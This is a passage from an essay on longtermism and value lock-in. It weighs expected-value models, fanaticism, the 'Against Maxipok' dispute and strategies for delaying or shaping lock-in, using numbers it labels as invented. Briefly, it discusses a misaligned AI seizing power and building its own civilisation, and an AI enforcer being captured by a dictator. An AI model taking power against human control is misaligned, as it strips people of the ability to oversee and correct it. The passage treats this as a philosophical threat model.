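Lock-in could remove the first problem. An institution with a 90% chance of lasting a million years would have a yearly risk of collapse of about one in ten million. If collapse were the only nullifying event, and $1 million changed the institution's prospects by the same tiny p, the spending would be worth about 15 million units in Tarsney's model with space settlement, even if the institution made the future only 1% better.

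But lock-in doesn't remove the second problem. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that somebody else would have created the same institution, the spending would be worth far less than the health work, however long the institution lasted. People who want a lasting effect should therefore look for cases where both success and failure would be hard to reverse, such as efforts to prevent a permanent dictatorship.

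### Comparing three projects

The following numbers are invented to illustrate how these factors affect a choice. Three projects cost the same:

- **An ordinary reform** improves the world by 1 unit a year and has a 1% chance of reversal each year. It lasts 100 years on average, so it is worth about 100 units.
- **A lock-in project** raises by one percentage point the chance that the same improvement lasts for a million years. It is worth 0.01 × 1 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units.
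- **An extinction project** cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The future would be worth 10 units a year for a million years, so the project is worth 0.001 × 10 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units.

The last two come out equal, and a hundred times better than the first. But changing one assumption at a time can produce almost any ranking:

| Changed assumption | Ordinary reform | Lock-in project | Extinction project |
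|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Civilisation lasts only 10,000 years | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Others would have locked in the same improvement 10,000 years later | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| The "permanent" improvement has a 0.01% yearly chance of reversal | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| The lock-in project also adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of locking in something equally bad | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
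| Another civilisation would probably replace ours, so extinction costs 75% less | 100 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| The future is worth 100 units a year | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The last row assumes that the improvement is still worth 1 unit a year, which makes it one of Ord's gains. If it were an enhancement that made every year 10% better, its value would rise tenfold too, and the two long-term projects would still be equal.

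The lock-in project is especially sensitive to small errors in estimating persistence. A 0.01% yearly chance of reversal removes 99% of the project's value, even though an arrangement that safe would outlast nearly every institution in history. People who plan to lock something in would therefore need to know roughly how durable it will be, not just that it will be very durable.

### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

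Expected value can also favour projects that will almost certainly achieve nothing. Suppose a fourth project has a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing a future worth 10¹⁷ units. Its expected value is 100,000 units, ten times that of the lock-in project. Many people would hesitate to give up a certain benefit for such a small chance. Philosophers call the willingness to make that trade fanaticism.

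Tarsney's argument for longtermism may depend on very small probabilities. He gives only a one-in-a-thousand chance to large-scale space settlement, and a further one-in-a-thousand chance to a nullifying rate of one in a million or less. Even so, the $1 million spent on existential risk has an expected value of at least 47 units. But nearly all of that value comes from cases where both assumptions hold and the money prevents extinction, which have a joint probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Tarsney allows that someone with more optimistic assumptions could put this probability at 10⁻⁸ or more, and he leaves open how small a probability must be before people may ignore it.

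Who is deciding also matters, because the worry about tiny probabilities applies much more to a donor than to a government. If it took $100 billion to raise the chance of a good lock-in by one percentage point, a donor with $1 million would raise that chance by about one in ten million. A government deciding whether its military AI should obey the constitution or the president might change it by several percentage points.

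This fits Thorstad's view in *The scope of longtermism* (2021) that long-term effects may settle fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. Lock-in could be a decisive consideration for people designing a world government but irrelevant to most charitable giving.

### Is extinction really an exception?

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill questions whether preventing extinction avoids the wash-out objection. He thinks another species would probably rebuild civilisation if humans alone died out, and he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of space at around 50%. In round figures, with a 50% chance that another species on Earth replaces us and a 50% chance that aliens do if it doesn't, our region has only a 25% chance of staying empty, so human extinction would mainly change who lives here.

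If these replacements would be about as good as we are, preventing human extinction is still worthwhile, but its long-term value falls by 75%. If they would be much better than us, preventing our extinction could even be harmful in the long run. Concluding that human survival is good for the distant future therefore requires some view about how good different civilisations would be.

MacAskill makes a similar point about AI. A misaligned AI that took power would probably build a large civilisation of its own, so anyone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of the distant future must believe that humans would do better. MacAskill sees no strong reason to think people can judge this but can't judge whether, for instance, American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future.

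This is an effective reply to people who think that only extinction and AI takeover have predictable long-term effects. It doesn't refute a more thorough sceptic, who could accept that the long-term effects of AI takeover are unpredictable too and still oppose it for the sake of people alive now. It may also be harder to compare two human governments than to compare human control with AI takeover. An AI with goals that nobody chose might care about nothing that people value, whereas two human governments would probably share many concerns. MacAskill replies that human-directed futures could still vary dramatically in value, but we may still struggle to tell which of them is better.

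### The dispute over maxipok

Bostrom proposed that people trying to do as much good as possible should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule maxipok. Someone who followed it would try to prevent extinction and the worst kinds of lock-in, but would not try to turn an acceptable future into a better one.

MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Against Maxipok* (Effective Altruism Forum, 20 January 2026) that the Maxipok rule depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy. Dichotomy holds that nearly all possible futures are either close to the best or close to worthless. If so, the only important task is to reach one of the futures close to the best.

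They give an example in which maxipok fails. Governments fear that terrorists will use biological weapons to wipe out humanity. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would lock in authoritarian control that made the whole future 5% worse. If a free future is worth 100, refusing the world government gives an expected value of 99, and accepting it gives 95. A follower of maxipok would accept the world government, but accepting would be right only if the risk of extinction were above 5%.

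MacAskill and Assadi consider reasons to believe in Dichotomy. One is that societies good enough to survive might all be drawn towards the best values, but an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care. Another is that there might be a low upper limit on how good the future can be, so most surviving civilisations would come close to it. But there is probably no matching limit on how bad the future can be, and if enough possible futures are terrible, preventing extinction could make things worse on average.

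The third reason is that the best use of resources might produce vastly more value than any other, so a civilisation either adopts it or achieves almost nothing. They reply that different groups may control different parts of space. If groups with a third of the resources use them in the best way, the future will be about a third as good as it could be. Nobody knows which of these theories is right, so we should also expect a spread of possible values, including many in the middle.

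Forethought's full paper, *Beyond Existential Risk*, appeared a day after the forum post. It adds that the argument for caring about the long term doesn't require utilitarianism or accepting every gamble with a higher expected value.

#### Do most lock-ins count as catastrophes?

One forum commenter replied that maxipok is a rule of thumb, which can be useful without always being right. Bostrom himself called it a rule of thumb at best. The commenter also found it plausible that a weaker version of Dichotomy holds, in which most lock-ins that lead away from the best outcomes might leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Ord suggests that an event can still count as an existential catastrophe if up to about a tenth of the future's value remains. By that standard, these lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, and people who followed maxipok would already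 be trying to prevent them.

This reply removes much of the practical disagreement if its numbers are right. Suppose there are ten possible bad lock-ins, each with a 1% chance of happening. If nine would destroy 95% of the future's value and one would destroy 5%, the milder one accounts for less than 1% of the expected loss, so ignoring it makes little difference. If five would destroy 95% and five would destroy 50%, the milder ones account for about a third. Nobody has good evidence about which case is closer to the truth.

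Another commenter thought that dividing space among many groups might support Dichotomy. With two independent groups, each with a 50% chance of using its resources well, the result could easily be 0%, 50% or 100% of the best possible. With 10,000 such groups, it would very probably be between 49% and 51%. Most futures in which humanity survived would then be about equally good, so survival would seem to be what mattered.

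However, this assumes that nobody can affect all the groups at once. If educating the groups better before they set out raised each one's chance of using its resources well from 50% to 51%, the expected value of the future would rise by 2%.

In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) gives a broader reason to look beyond survival. He thinks that even if humanity survives, it will probably achieve only a small fraction of what it could. Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of the best possible future. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, while doubling how well survivors do would raise it to 16%. This shows that improving the future has more to offer, but not that it is easier to do. The first commenter similarly objected that *Against Maxipok* shows some actions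 could beat maxipok without showing how to find them.

### Preventing, delaying or shaping lock-in

People who accept that lock-in matters can try to prevent it, postpone it, keep more options available in the meantime, or influence what becomes permanent.

The value of preventing lock-in depends on what would happen otherwise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a good lock-in worth 100, a 20% chance of a bad one worth nothing, and a 60% chance that the future stays open. The table gives the expected value of the future under different strategies.

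| Strategy | Open future worth 60 | Open future worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 56 | 44 |
| Prevent all lock-in | 60 | 40 |
| Halve the chance of a bad lock-in | 62 | 48 |
| Move five percentage points from bad lock-in to good | 61 | 49 |

Preventing all lock-in is worse than doing nothing if an open future would go badly, for instance because ruthless groups would keep winning. It is also probably the hardest strategy to carry out, since somebody would have to stop every group that wanted permanence. Halving the chance of a bad lock-in is a good strategy whether an open future would go well or badly. It also requires less agreement about values than choosing a good lock-in, because people with very different ideals can agree that a permanent dictatorship would be bad.

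In his Forethought essay, MacAskill gives another reason to focus on dictatorship. He thinks people who seize total power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, so their rule could be much worse than an average person's. *Against Maxipok* and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* both recommend spreading power over AI more widely. The second suggests distributing data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and making sure many parties keep access to the most advanced AI.

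#### Delay

Ord's formulas help estimate how much value a delay would lose. With the earlier figures, postponing all progress by ten years would lose about 90 units, out of a future worth 10 million. The delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good lock-in, instead of a worthless one, by just one in 100,000, a gain of 100 units. But if it also raised the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, the loss of 100 units would cancel that gain. The formulas also don't account for fairness to people who die waiting for delayed medicine.

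More time could improve decisions considerably. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the past century's technological progress happened ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

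People can gain time without slowing all technology. MacAskill and Assadi suggest postponing particular irreversible decisions, such as how to allocate resources in space, and requiring governments to renew major treaties at intervals. They add that some decisions may be better made earlier. For example, countries may have to agree to share power before any of them expects to win.

#### Options and accidental harm

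According to the encyclopedia article *Longtermism*, MacAskill recommends in his 2022 book that when it isn't clear what would help, people take actions that look good on many different views, build up options, learn more and avoid harm. For instance, training experts on the legal rights of AI systems would be useful whether those systems turn out to deserve extensive rights or none. But options are only useful if somebody can act on them, and they can disappear while people are still learning.

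In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) give a reason to take accidental harm seriously. They agree with MacAskill that people sometimes do good to others for its own sake and rarely do harm for its own sake. But they argue that harm is easier to do in practice than good, so accidental effects are more likely to be harmful. They add that what people do for themselves and those close to them tends to harm others as a side effect.

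This matters most for attempts to shape what becomes permanent. In the comparison of three projects, the lock-in project lost 90% of its value when it also made a bad lock-in slightly more likely. An AI system built to enforce a fair constitution might have this effect if a dictator could capture it and change its instructions. People who only prevent a takeover can also do harm by accident, but they are less likely to create a powerful enforcer that keeps their mistakes in place.

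Persson and Savulescu also accept that values could become locked in, but doubt that these will include concern for the distant future. They think people will stay partial to themselves and those close to them unless moral enhancement changes human motivation. If so, longtermists can't count on future leaders to share their concerns. But enhancement would be risky, since it could entrench its designers' moral mistakes.

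Shaping lock-in also requires more agreement than preventing a catastrophe. As another commenter on *Against Maxipok* observed, the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values, or even which way of making decisions, to lock in. Countries should find it easier to agree to postpone a permanent settlement than to agree on one, provided that none expects to gain a decisive lead in the meantime.
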